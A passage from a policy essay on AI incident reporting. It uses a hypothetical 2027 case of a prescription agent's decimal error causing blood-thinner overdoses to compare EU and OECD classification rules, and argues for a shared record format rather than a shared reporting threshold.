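On 4 May 2027, a pharmacy chain in Belgium updates the AI agent that prepares its repeat prescriptions. A software firm built the agent on the chatbot company's model. After the update, the agent sometimes drops a decimal point, so some patients receive 25 mg of a blood thinner instead of 2.5 mg. By 9 May, 41 patients have taken the wrong dose. Three go to hospital with bleeding, and an 84-year-old man with heart failure dies at home on 10 May. The chain discovers the error on 12 May, and the software firm tells the chatbot company on 20 May.

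| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actual or potential harm | Harm to 4 people, near misses for 37 |
| Type of harm | Physical |
| Severity | 1 death (level 3), 3 hospital stays (level 2) |
| Reversibility | Death irreversible, recovery of the others expected within a month |
| System | Prescription agent, from the software firm |
| Model | The chatbot company's model, from a pre-training run in 2026 |
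| Stage | On the market |
| Kind of event | Malfunction, no misuse |
| Causal evidence | Established for the hospital stays, suspected for the death |
| Event | 4 to 10 May |
| Discovery | 12 May by the pharmacy chain, 20 May by the model's provider |
| Report | 28 May |
| Count | 1 cause, 41 people, 1 pharmacy chain |

This example assumes that the model has systemic risk and the chatbot company has signed the Code. The model is on the market and was trained in 2026, so the extension for older models doesn't apply. The death falls under point (a) of Article 3(49), and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The outer limit for reporting is 30 May, ten days after 20 May, so the company's report of 28 May meets it. If a post-mortem on 25 May had ruled out the drug as the cause of death, only the hospital stays would remain, and the deadline would be 4 June.

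Under the OECD's definitions, the event is an AI incident because three people were injured. If the overdose contributed to the death, the event is a serious AI incident. The OECD has no rule for suspected causes, so a careful reviewer would enter "serious incident" and mark it as provisional. If the post-mortem ruled out the drug as a cause, the classification would depend on whether Belgium treated three hospital stays as serious.

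### Objections

Fields for deaths, dates and costs could be fixed now, because they won't become outdated. The lists of causes and technologies could have version numbers and regular revisions, as the medical device codes do. Revisions would help answer the objection that it is too early to fix the categories. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy built around the AI methods used before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Similarly, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applied an MIT list of safety measures to news reports of how people and organisations had responded to incidents, and had to add four categories, including legal action and denial. The added categories made up between 37 and 42 percent of the labels in the three databases studied.

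A better objection is that classifying incidents in detail takes too much work. One CSET taxonomy for the AI Incident Database has 70 criteria, and according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its entries. A company in the middle of an emergency will have even less patience for this work, so the first report should require little. In the pharmacy example, the company needs the facts for most of the fields anyway to know whether it must report, and it can add the rest in later updates. Dixon and Frase also suggest a shorter form for members of the public.

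Companies will be tempted to choose a low severity level. Asking for measurements makes this harder, because a false number of deaths is easier to disprove than a severity level that is too low. But a company could still enter "unknown" or not look for victims. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, like the one that examines air crashes in the United States. Without an outside check, severity figures will be least reliable for incidents that only the company can see.

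A database can't change what EU or Californian law requires companies to report, so legal definitions can't simply be merged. This last objection is an argument against a common threshold, but not against a common record.

### A shared format or a shared threshold

Jurisdictions can describe incidents in a shared record format without sharing a threshold for which ones people must report. From the same fields in the pharmacy record, an official in California could see that the overdose matches none of the state's four categories, while the AI Office could see that it requires a report within ten days.

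Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist, but that differing definitions must eventually be reconciled because they create legal duties. They are right that a single threshold would save companies work. But governments disagree about how much reporting they want, and a compromise might well be closer to California's threshold than to the EU's. For early warning, keeping the EU's broader duty is better than giving it up for a uniform threshold.

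A common format is much easier to achieve. The OECD already has a framework that countries can extend, and its seven mandatory criteria need only a few additions, especially the dates, the model and the strength of the evidence. In the EU, changing Article 3(49) would require a new law, but the Commission can revise its own templates. It could start by giving each incident an identifier that the chatbot company, the software firm and the national authority all use, so that a death reported by all three is counted only once.
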